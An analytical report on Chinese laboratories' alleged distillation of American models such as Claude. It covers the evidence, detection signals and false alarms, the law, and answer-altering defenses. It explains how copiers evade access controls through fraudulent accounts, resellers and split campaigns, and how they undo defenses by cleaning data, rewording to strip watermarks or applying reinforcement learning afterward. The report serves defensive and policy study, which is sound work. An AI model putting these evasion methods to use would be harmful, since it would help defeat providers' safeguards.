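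Anthropic's own report offers little support for the claim. Only one of the distillation cases it covers, from December 2025 to August 2026, involved Fable, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was Zhipu's. Zhipu wanted the model's hacking skills, gave up when the safeguards got in the way, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus. The public evidence therefore suggests that Moonshot more likely distilled Opus than Fable, though the agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, or Moonshot may have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller.

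The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, since that figure covers only the computing for V3's final run. But even at o1's list price, buying as many answers as the smaller models distilled from R1 were trained on would have added less than 5% to that figure.

### How much of the catching up distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to NDTV. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

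CNAS argued that companies would not go to such trouble for a small gain, and that argument has since grown stronger. After Anthropic exposed them in February, Moonshot and DeepSeek expanded their operations. In two weeks in July, DeepSeek ran about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had previously attributed to it. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would have cost about $30 million at $20 per million tokens. Alibaba probably paid much less, since the accounts were fraudulent and subscriptions are cheaper than the API, but the effort is no longer obviously trivial.

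But the companies also used Claude for other purposes. Alibaba's engineers had it work on software and research into model design, and NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude's programming tool for its internal development. Those uses speed up a laboratory much as a good programmer would, without any model being trained on the answers. Forwarding customers' requests to Claude brings in revenue and saves scarce chips. It may even be a sign that distillation had fallen short, because DeepSeek chose to forward requests from users of programming tools, and it would have had less reason to do that if its own model had caught up with Claude at programming. DeepSeek may also, or instead, have wanted to collect realistic examples for training.

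Lambert assessed the February campaigns in Interconnects. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would probably have a negligible effect on its next model, and guessed that they came from a small team unknown to much of the company. He thought Moonshot and MiniMax had made enough exchanges to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in Chinese laboratories' abilities at that stage, because reinforcement learning depends on the student's own attempts, and these laboratories are very good at it.

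He wrote this before the September figures. He dismissed DeepSeek's campaign because of its size, so his argument doesn't apply to 12 million exchanges in two weeks. His point about reinforcement learning still holds, though the use of models as graders complicates it. Zhipu used Claude to judge model outputs and to write tasks, solutions and tests, so American models may contribute more to reinforcement learning than a comparison of copied answers would suggest.

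Anthropic says its own research found that distillation gives "significant uplift" in programming, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But it gives no scores, model sizes or description of the student model, so readers can't tell whether the result applies to a student already near the frontier.

R1-Zero supports the skeptics most strongly on reasoning in 2025, though it needed a strong pre-trained model and problems a program could check. The 2026 campaigns aimed mostly at long programming tasks and tool use. A program can check much of that work too, but building realistic tasks takes a lot of labor, and a teacher model that already does them well can save much of it. Distillation probably explains more of the recent progress in these skills than of R1's progress in mathematics.

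### Why the lag does not settle it

Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate is based on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 50 tests. SCSP read approximate gaps off Epoch AI's chart.

| Date | Gap between the best American and Chinese models, in index points |
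|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 |
| January 2025 (R1) | about 3 |
| November 2025 | about 9 |
| Mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 |

The best score rose by about 15 points per year after April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the five-point gap in 2026 equals roughly four months of progress.

Both sides cite the short lag as evidence. The American agencies argue that distillation shortens development, so they would expect copiers to have a short lag. China's Ministry of Commerce argues that a short lag leaves too little time to copy. The ministry's argument works against a claim about one pair of models, such as Fable 5 and K3, but fails as a general defense because a laboratory can distill last year's models while it builds this year's.

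An analyst can't decide between them from the lag alone. Suppose one laboratory would need 12 months to match an American model alone, and distillation saves it five. A second laboratory needs seven months and never queries an American model. Both lag by seven months. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst would have to know how long the first laboratory would have taken without distillation, which would require the missing experiment. Published methods, hiring, better chips and a developer's own discoveries also shorten the lag. Lambert adds that Chinese laboratories' different approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer than they are.

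The changes in the gap are more informative than its size, and they fit the official account badly. Most of the narrowing happened between September 2023 and January 2025, while the agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". The gap then widened during 2025, when, by the agencies' account, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all distilling. A defender of that account could reply that Chinese developers were already training on ChatGPT's outputs in 2023, unnoticed or openly, and that the gap would have widened further without the later campaigns. Both points could be true, but the index can't confirm them. SCSP also cautions that convergence does not establish causation and that Chinese companies have made genuine engineering gains.

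A better test would be to cut off the supply of answers and see whether the student models improve more slowly. Something like this began in late 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times from November 26, says that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion weights. One unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is the most direct evidence so far that a Chinese laboratory depended on answers from American models to stay on schedule.

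This is still thin evidence, because it rests on one person's account, models often run late, and on November 19 new American rules had begun to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. The source expected those rules to push the launch into 2027. Moonshot similarly said that losing its overseas computing would stretch the time between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that the company says matches models three or four times its size because of a new design. If outside testing confirms that claim, the model's progress owes something to engineering as well as to any model it may have been distilled from.

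After OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models for distillation, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes the same Reuters reporting. Moonshot would have had little reason to switch if it valued the models' answers only slightly. Its next releases may show whether Google's and Meta's models work as well for distillation as Claude did, but the new chip rules will make any slowdown hard to interpret.

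## Limiting who can query the model

OpenAI and Anthropic had to recognize Moonshot's requests among everyone else's before they could shut it out. A request may pass through several companies on its way to the model, and each learns something different about who sent it.

### From the user to the provider

CNAS sorts the evidence of a distillation campaign into four kinds of signal. Prompt signals come from the text of the requests, such as thousands of requests for worked solutions to one type of problem. Identity signals include the account's name, payment card and age. Network signals include where a request came from and whether that matches the address on the account. Behavioral signals build up over time, such as many accounts using the same template or all moving to a new model the day it is released.

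A developer gets nearly all of this from customers who use its own API. It can read their prompts, check their payment details and watch their accounts for months.

Many customers reach the same models through a cloud platform instead. When a company uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon receives the request and sees all four kinds of signal, while Anthropic may see few or none. Amazon promises its customers not to share their prompts and answers with the companies that made the models. CNAS notes that the cloud companies also have less reason to look for copiers, because their business doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead. They also sell access to open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

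A routing service such as OpenRouter gives software developers a single connection to models from many companies. It can send each request to the cheapest or best-suited model and switch when a provider fails. The company running the model may then see the routing service's credentials and network address instead of the customer's. The routing service could identify the customer but has no obligation to. OpenRouter customers can choose a setting that limits them to models whose developers permit distillation, but they don't have to use it. A customer can also run routing software on its own computers, in which case no outside company has a record linking the requests.

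Proxy resellers sell access to American models in places where the providers don't offer it, mainly China. Most of their traffic seems to be ordinary work such as programming and translation. CNAS found that the largest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had made more than 50,000 sales. Some resellers could see who their customers are and what they ask, but customers pay them to hide this.

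| Route | What the company running the model can see | Who else may know the user |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | All four kinds of signal | Nobody |
| Cloud platform | All four, but the developer sees little | Nobody |
| Routing service | The prompts, with the service's identity and network in place of the user's | The routing service |
| Proxy reseller | The prompts, with a purchased identity, a rerouted network and mixed behavior | Sometimes the reseller |

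The prompt is the only signal that an intermediary can't remove, because the model needs it to answer. Alibaba's fixed instruction asking Claude to write out its reasoning is one example of such a signal. But honest customers also ask for worked solutions, tested programs and grades. OpenAI sells tools that let customers train small models on the outputs of its large ones, so even an open request for training data may be legitimate.

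### Campaigns split among several providers

Suppose a copier wants a million programming answers and gets 200,000 from each of five companies that serve the same model. Each company investigates any group of related accounts that collects more than 300,000 similar answers. None of the five opens an investigation, although the copier has collected more than three times that number in total. A routing service that selects companies by lowest price can split traffic this way unintentionally.

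Dividing the requests among accounts has a similar effect within one company. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June were spread over almost 25,000 accounts and 45 days, an average of about 26 a day for each account. A programmer could easily reach that in a morning. The real distribution was surely less even, but at that average a limit on each account does little against a copier with thousands of them.

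The companies could find such campaigns more easily by sharing what they see. CNAS proposes a forum modeled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members exchange hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist videos and images. Members of the new forum would exchange hashes of suspicious prompts without revealing the text. If hashes from two companies matched, the companies would know to compare the accounts behind them. Ordinary hashes change completely when a single word changes, so the forum would need a type that stays similar for similar prompts.

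OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information about distillation by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. CNAS thinks the Frontier Model Forum could plausibly host a larger effort, but as of June its members did not include xAI, and CNAS wanted it to admit routing services too.

### False alarms

The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists warning signs that a provider can look for in its own records. According to Help Net Security's summary, they include round-the-clock use without human pauses, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. All of these have innocent explanations. For example, a company's automated software runs at night, and a new customer may have subscribed for a large job.

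Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Assume that a provider has a million accounts and that 1 in 10,000 is distilling, which makes 100 accounts. The provider's test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 99 copiers and 9,999 honest customers, so the share of flagged accounts that are guilty is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

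If an employee spent 15 minutes on each flagged account, reviewing them all would take more than 2,500 hours, over a year of full-time work for one person. If the provider instead closed every flagged account, it would lose about 100 honest customers for each copier.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Guilty share of flagged accounts |
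|---|---|
| As above | 1% |
| The test wrongly flags 1 honest account in 10,000 | about 50% |
| The provider adds a second, independent test with the same error rates | about 50% |
| 1 account in 100 is distilling | 50% |

The second test helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A university group with permission to build training data might look suspicious in both its prompts and its query volume, so tests based on those two signals would often be wrong about the same customer.

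The last row is the most useful in practice. A provider can start its search with accounts connected to a known reseller. Copiers are likely to be more common among them, so the same imperfect test becomes much more reliable.

Looking at groups of accounts helps even more. Suppose 20 honest accounts share a payment card and the 1% test errs independently on each. The chance that it would flag 10 of them is less than one in 100 trillion. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because 20 employees of one company may all run the same software. But a cluster of suspicious accounts is still far stronger evidence than any one of them.

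A provider can also match its response to how confident it is that a customer is copying the model. Proving identity takes an honest customer a few minutes, so the provider can ask for it on weak evidence and close accounts only on strong evidence. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks for this purpose, and also suggest altering the answers that suspected copiers receive.

The rate of missed copiers is harder to know than the rate of false alarms. A provider hears complaints from customers it wrongly bans, but it has no list of actual copiers to check its test against. The published counts are therefore minimums.

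Providers need to detect copying quickly as well as accurately. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days come to about 860,000 a day, slightly more than the 800,000 examples on which it had trained R1's smaller students. Many exchanges would not have made usable examples, but at that pace a copier could still collect a data set of that size within days, and a provider that took a month to recognize the campaign would be too late to stop it. Early detection would do more against copiers who want long programming sessions, which take many more tokens per example, and against those who need fresh answers from each new model.

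### Answers that arrive without an account

A copier can get some of a model's answers without querying it. Any company that passes a conversation along can save it. A business that builds a customer-service program on Claude, for example, has a record of its users' questions and Claude's replies. An ordinary user can also save a programming session or post it online. Gudibande and colleagues trained their 2023 imitation models mostly on ChatGPT conversations that users had published.

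A company can buy these records, as SenseTime allegedly did, or collect them directly through a reseller like the one MiniMax allegedly set up. CNAS also cites a finding by the House Select Committee on China that major resellers send traffic through China Telecom and China Unicom, two state-linked carriers, so Chinese authorities may have access to some of that traffic.

Identity checks do not help here, because the people who made the queries may be who they claim to be. Their prompts come from real work and look like it. Monitoring could detect a reseller with thousands of customers behind a few accounts, but probably not a software company that sells its own records.

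Logs have drawbacks as training data because the buyer cannot choose the questions, and many conversations are trivial, repetitive or abandoned halfway. A copier who wants solutions to 50,000 particular chemistry problems would do better using an account to query the model. For training programming agents, though, logs of professionals' sessions may be better than anything a copier could invent, because they contain realistic tasks, the model's attempts and often test results that show whether those attempts succeeded.

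Distillation can also happen indirectly, through open-weight models. If a company distills an American model and publishes the student's weights, anyone can download the student and distill it in turn. CNAS warns that other Chinese developers can then distill these gains freely. Whoever distills the student never contacts the American provider, so the provider has no requests to inspect or accounts to close.

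The second copier usually has a weaker teacher, because the first distillation loses some ability. But an open-weight teacher can be easier to learn from than a stronger closed one, because the copier can read its full reasoning traces, see its token probabilities and use it to score the student's attempts, all of which commercial providers normally prevent.

American developers benefit from this too. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to make early training data for Inkling. The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* reports that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, acknowledged building a product on a Chinese open model. If Kimi learned from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Inkling without anyone at Thinking Machines querying Claude.

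Therefore, if one company distills a model and publishes the copy's weights, it weakens the provider's access controls against every other company. A provider might stop nine of ten companies from distilling its model, but those nine can still learn from the tenth company's model once its weights are published. They get the abilities later, and only those that survived the first distillation.

### What the law adds

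A provider's first legal tool is its contract. Mahmood, in written testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, noted that the American companies' accusations describe violations of their terms of service. A breach lets the provider close the account and, in principle, sue the customer. Neither remedy helps much against someone in another country who signed up under a false name.

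CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials to reach American systems may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorized access to computers. Trade-secret law fits less well. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* points out that it is unsettled whether answers a company sells to the public can be its trade secrets, and that any indictment of people in China would be difficult to enforce.

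In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a reseller that used stolen credentials to access OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and make sexual images of people without their consent. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Fraud law is also a poor fit for a company that buys conversation logs from honest customers, because that company has not deceived the provider.

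Export controls seem better suited to foreign copiers, but they may not cover API queries. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods, software and technology. The department does not currently treat answering queries through an API as an export of a controlled item, so a listing may not forbid an American company from answering a listed company's prompts. Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping China's military modernize, and Anthropic still counted 3.4 million exchanges from Zhipu in the summer of 2026. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), Commerce had listed no company for distillation as of mid-October.

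The Remote Access Security Act might close the gap by letting Commerce regulate remote use of controlled equipment. Since models run on controlled chips, CNAS reads the bill as covering queries as well as rented computers. The House has passed it (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The November rule on overseas data centers doesn't close the gap, because it concerns supplying computing power, not answering prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI already try to keep listed companies out, so even under a complete ban on serving them, providers would still have the problem of recognizing them.

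The White House memorandum of April 2026, NSTM-4, committed the administration to tell American companies what it knows about foreign distillation campaigns, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It created no penalties. The September advisory partly delivers on the promises to share information and develop best practices by naming companies, describing their methods and telling providers what to look for.

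H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. It would give the government 180 days from enactment to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" and which suppliers of fraudulent accounts had helped them. The government would publish their names, and the responsible agencies would decide by majority vote whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that allows financial sanctions. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

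The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting features of "closed-source, American-owned" models. A Chinese laboratory that learns from another Chinese laboratory's open-weight model would fall outside that purpose, even if that model had learned from Claude.

Critics also think the definition is too loose. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes objections that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and can change at any time. The critics would require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and a public summary of the evidence against each listed company. That narrower test would also address much of Lambert's worry about academic work, but it would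 not cover a company that bought its transcripts from vendors.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, H.R. 8283, by 43 votes to 0 in April (The Lobby News, *H.R. 8283 · 119th Congress · House*). It does not appear to have gone further, and in mid-November Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Its best chance was to be added to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills under discussion for that package. In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) named three measures that congressional leaders had cleared for the final version, all about chips or the machines that make them. Neither list includes H.R. 8283. Unless it passes before the new Congress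 meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. The agency would have to distinguish attacks from ordinary sharing among open-model developers. The bill went to the House science committee, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).

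Antitrust law may also discourage the companies from pooling their signals. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year. But these rules don't clearly cover distillation, because a copier who pays for an account and asks questions has not broken into anything. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges would probably survive a legal challenge, but cautious company lawyers will slow them as long as every case needs its own analysis.

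The Stored Communications Act is a separate problem because it restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' communications, with an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property. Nobody has settled whether that exception covers routine sharing across an industry. CNAS asks the government to confirm that companies may exchange account indicators, network addresses and hashed prompts, without the prompts themselves or personal details of legitimate users.

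To address the antitrust problem, four members of Congress from both parties proposed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in 2026, which would let developers share information about distillation and other threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). Earlier that year, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Eastland did not report it among the measures that cleared.

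### How much access limits can achieve

The best evidence that providers can limit access is that they found the campaigns even though the copiers used false accounts and resellers. The limits may also have hindered the copiers, since Moonshot reportedly had to look for other teacher models and safeguards may have contributed to Z.AI's delay.

Bans also cost the resellers money. CNAS found that CloseAI, a large reseller that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. But budgeting for bans may also mean that CloseAI expects to survive them. Just Security describes private defenses as triage, because banned accounts were replaced within hours and the companies behind them faced no serious consequences. DeepSeek's activity grew enormously after Anthropic exposed it in February.

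Lambert's view that fully restricting distillation is almost impossible fits this record better than any claim that providers can stop it. Customers want broad access, and they have good reasons to use the cloud platforms and routing services that make detection harder. But Lambert's claim is about stopping distillation completely. A provider still achieves something if it cuts the number of exchanges a copier collects from 150 million to 5 million, or forces the copier to use a weaker teacher, especially if the copier wants long agent sessions rather than a few hundred thousand worked solutions.

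The fourth premise of the argument therefore mostly holds for a model that anyone can buy access to. Determined copiers can get enough answers to copy a narrow skill, and the provider is unlikely to stop them in time. It is much less certain that they can keep getting enough answers to keep up with a frontier model across many skills, release after release. That depends partly on how much information the companies are willing and legally able to share with each other.

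## Changing the answers so that they teach less

A provider that cannot keep every copier out can still try to make the collected answers less useful for training. This is called a distillation defense. It is difficult because honest customers read the same answers. An accountant wants to see the working behind a figure to check it, and a student model learns from the same working.

A designer therefore has to watch two quantities at once. Jiang, whose DistillGuard experiments compared nine defenses, defines them as ratios of test scores:

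$$\text{DE} = \frac{\text{student's score with the defense}}{\text{student's score without it}} \qquad \text{DC} = 1 - \frac{\text{teacher's score with the defense}}{\text{teacher's score without it}}$$

A good defense keeps both distillation effectiveness (DE) and distillation cost (DC) low. DE is 1 when the defense has no effect, and it falls as the student learns less. DC is the share of its score that the teacher loses to the defense, so it measures the harm to customers.

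Both ratios can mislead. If a provider strips the steps from a correct mathematics solution, an automatic test of the final answer finds no loss of quality, although the customer can no longer check the reasoning. The other ratio, DE, ignores what the student could do before training. Suppose a student scores 60 before training, 68 after training on normal answers and 61 after training on defended ones. DE is 0.90, which looks like failure, yet the defense removed seven eighths of the gain. None of Jiang's ten experiments tested the student before training, so a DE near 1 in them could hide a real effect.

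### Hiding the working

Most large providers already hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary. Customers lose little, since they still get the full answer. But student models still learn a good deal from summaries and from the steps in the visible answer.

Removing those visible steps more than halved the MATH score of Jiang's student, giving a DE of 0.46. This was the only large effect in 27 combinations of defense and test. The other 26 values lay between 0.93 and 1.03, including those for removing explanations from programs and for cutting off every answer after 512 or 1,024 tokens. But many customers would refuse to pay for answers without the visible steps.

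Agents give developers more places to hide information or plant false information. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes two defenses revealed when the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. One summarizes the model's reasoning between tool calls. The other silently adds made-up tool definitions to the model's instructions, presumably so that a student trained on the logs learns to call tools that don't exist.

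### Rewording answers and planting errors

A provider can also have a second model reword each answer. Jiang tried this at three strengths, and the student trained on the most heavily reworded answers scored 69.4% on MATH, slightly above the 67.8% it reached with the originals. This is consistent with students learning mainly from the steps, which rewording preserves. Other researchers rewrite reasoning traces to make them harder to learn from. Allouah and colleagues found that one such method could seriously degrade the traces.

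In a cruder approach, Jiang replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the teacher's answers with plausible wrong ones. At 30%, the student's rating for general conversation fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its mathematics score barely changed and its Python score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. That rise is four problems out of 164 and is probably due to chance. At the same rate, customers of the API would get wrong answers to almost a third of their requests.

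These results probably overstate how well the defenses work, because Jiang assumed a copier who asked each question once and trained on every answer. A copier who discarded wrong answers would do better. However, the teacher and student both came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and a less similar pair might behave differently.

### Antidistillation sampling

In 2025, Yash Savani and colleagues proposed a subtler method called antidistillation sampling. The provider runs a small model alongside the teacher as a stand-in for the copier's student. Before the teacher generates each token, the provider estimates how much each candidate would help the stand-in learn, and lowers the probabilities of the most helpful ones.

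Allouah and colleagues derive the general form of such a rule. They treat distillation as a game in which the teacher may drift only a limited distance from its normal answers, and the student may be selective about which answers it learns from. For a given measure of usefulness, the teacher's best reply is

$$p_{\text{released}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{-\lambda v(y)}}{Z}$$

where $p(y)$ is the teacher's normal probability for $y$, $v(y)$ is the value of $y$ to a student, λ is the strength of the defense, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Savani's method estimates $v$ by working out how a training step would change the stand-in's performance on some task. Allouah and colleagues also tried a cheaper estimate, the logarithm of $p(y)/q(y)$, where $q$ is the stand-in's own probability. This lowers the probability of tokens that the teacher favors much more than the stand-in does. With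 that choice the rule becomes

$$p_{\text{released}}(y) \propto p(y)^{1-\lambda}\,q(y)^{\lambda}$$

which amounts to mixing the two models' scores. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is" again, with the same invented scores for the teacher and the student. If the stand-in matches the student exactly, customers get these probabilities:

| Strength λ | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
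| 0 (no defense) | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.25 | 89.9% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

At a strength of 0.5, a student that learned these probabilities perfectly would rise from 66.5% to 84.4% instead of 93.6%, keeping two thirds of its gain. Customers would get a wrong capital 15.6% of the time, up from 6.4%. At a strength of 1, the student learns nothing, but customers get answers no better than the small model's. The provider can't avoid this tradeoff for a single fact, because the token that helps the student is the correct answer.

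The method can do more when a question has several good answers. Suppose that 60% of the time the teacher starts the airplane-seat problem by multiplying 12 rows by eight seats, and otherwise it starts by noting that a quarter of the seats stay empty. Both openings lead to 24. If the first is worth 1 to the student and the second is worth 0, the first formula with λ = 1 cuts the first opening's frequency to 36%. Customers still get the right answer, and the student is trained on the more instructive solution less often.

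In practice, these defenses have made the service considerably worse for customers. Libon and colleagues report that on GSM8K, the school word problems, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. That is a better trade-off than in the Canberra example, but few companies could sell a model that had become 20% less accurate. The defenses also need much more computing. Allouah and colleagues report an overhead of about 2.9 times the teacher's normal running time for the strongest existing defense and 1.6 times for their own lighter one.

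Copiers can also undo part of the damage. Some of the altered text is visibly broken, such as a trace reproduced by Allouah and colleagues that degenerates into a single repeated word. Libon and colleagues found that simple cleaning of the collected text raised the student's accuracy significantly. When Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the most useful examples, its accuracy was roughly 50% higher than ordinary tests of the same defenses had suggested. They consider this a minimum, since a real copier could do more.

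### Giving different accounts the same luck

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged and controls the random numbers used to choose among tokens. Normally two people who send the same prompt get different answers because the software draws different random numbers for each. Here the numbers depend on the meaning of the question and on how many times that account has asked something similar. One account never draws the same numbers twice, so its answers are as good and varied as before. But two accounts asking similar questions for the first time draw the same numbers, so their answers tend to match.

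A copier who sends $T$ queries from each of $K$ accounts expects to collect $KT$ independent answers. In the simplest version of the method, which ignores the question, every account gets the same first answer, the same second answer, and so on, so the copier collects only $T$ different answers. Diao and colleagues show that the bound on a student's error on new examples then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$.

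In Anthropic's June figures for Alibaba, almost 25,000 accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. The simplest version of this defense would have left the copier with about 1,150 different answers and made the bound about 158 times worse. The full version would do far less, because it links only similar questions and a copier who wants many skills asks many different ones. Diao and colleagues designed it against copiers who concentrate on one skill. In their tests, students with 7 to 8 billion weights that learned from a Qwen3.5 model did worse at mathematics and programming when the defense was used.

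Calling the method lossless assumes that each honest customer has one account. Twenty engineers at one firm who ask similar questions from separate accounts would get similar answers, which matters if they wanted independent suggestions. The method also works only within one provider, unless all the companies serving a model derive their random numbers from the same secret key.

### Marks that show up later

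A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, such as a slight preference for certain words under a secret rule. A student trained on the text may inherit the pattern, and the provider can then test for it, but the watermark doesn't prevent the training. Diao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tom Sander and others, which detected traces of a watermark in a student even when only a small fraction of its training text carried one. Newer fingerprinting methods are designed specifically for students to inherit the pattern. Most schemes change the teacher's word choices a little, so they have a downside too.

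A reliable watermark could supply evidence that the accusations since 2025 have lacked. Account records show who sent the requests, but a watermark in the student model would show that it had trained on the answers. Even then, the student might have acquired the watermark innocently from web pages, as DeepSeek said V3 had taken in text written by OpenAI's models.

A copier may also reword the answers before training, to remove the pattern. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tests this in a benchmark that covers the stages of copying from the first query to the finished student. It includes six ways of copying a model and ten defenses. Three defenses look for suspicious queries, three alter the answers to make them less useful, three mark the answers, and one checks afterward whether one model descends from another. In the tests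 of the defenses, the teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the student started as Qwen2.5-7B.

Rewording the answers could weaken the watermarks, but it could also make the student less capable and less like its teacher. In the benchmark, the same defense could work well against one way of copying and poorly against another. Liu and colleagues did not combine their results into one score, because a watermark can succeed without lowering the student's ability. Most of their comparisons used 1,000 queries and none used more than 10,000, far fewer than a real campaign collects.

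### Testing the student after it has practiced

Tests of defenses usually measure the student right after it trains on the teacher's answers, but a serious copier would then use reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues asked whether the defenses still held after that step (*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

They first showed why a copier would combine distillation with reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 2.2% on three sets of mathematics problems before training, 19.8% after distillation, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% after both. Three Qwen models and a small Google model also did best with both, although the extra gain for the Qwen models was about a percentage point or less. Distillation did more than reinforcement learning to increase the share of problems that students solved at least once in up to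 128 tries. Reinforcement learning did more to make them reliable on a single try. A defense that lowers single-try accuracy may therefore achieve little if the student can still solve the problems occasionally, because later reinforcement learning can make it more reliable.

The researchers then applied antidistillation sampling at several strengths. The table gives average accuracy on the three problem sets, before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

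| Answers used for distillation | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | After RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Altered, teacher loses 10% of its accuracy | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

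For the Qwen student, the defense's 30% setting initially removed more than half of the gain from distillation, but the students trained on mildly altered answers caught up completely after reinforcement learning.

This is weaker evidence against the defense than it seems, because the Qwen student that never saw the teacher's answers also reached 40.3%. Unaltered answers added only 0.3 points in the end, so the defense had almost no gain to prevent. The Llama results are more informative. Unaltered answers added 3.6 points after reinforcement learning, while students trained on altered answers finished two to three points below a student that had learned without any teacher, so the defense worked. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that it can sometimes work, but suspect that the Llama students had simply learned from a worse teacher. They also consider even a 10% loss of accuracy more than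 a provider should accept.

Their case against summaries is stronger. The researchers compared Llama students trained on full reasoning traces with students trained on material based only on the summaries and answers a customer sees. The students trained on summaries did worse before reinforcement learning, but afterward the two groups did about equally well on the harder problems, whether the teacher was an open-weight model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini. The gain disappeared in a control that left out the summaries, so it came from the information in them. Some students trained on summaries still did slightly worse on easy problems, and a small gap between the groups opened after a second round of training.

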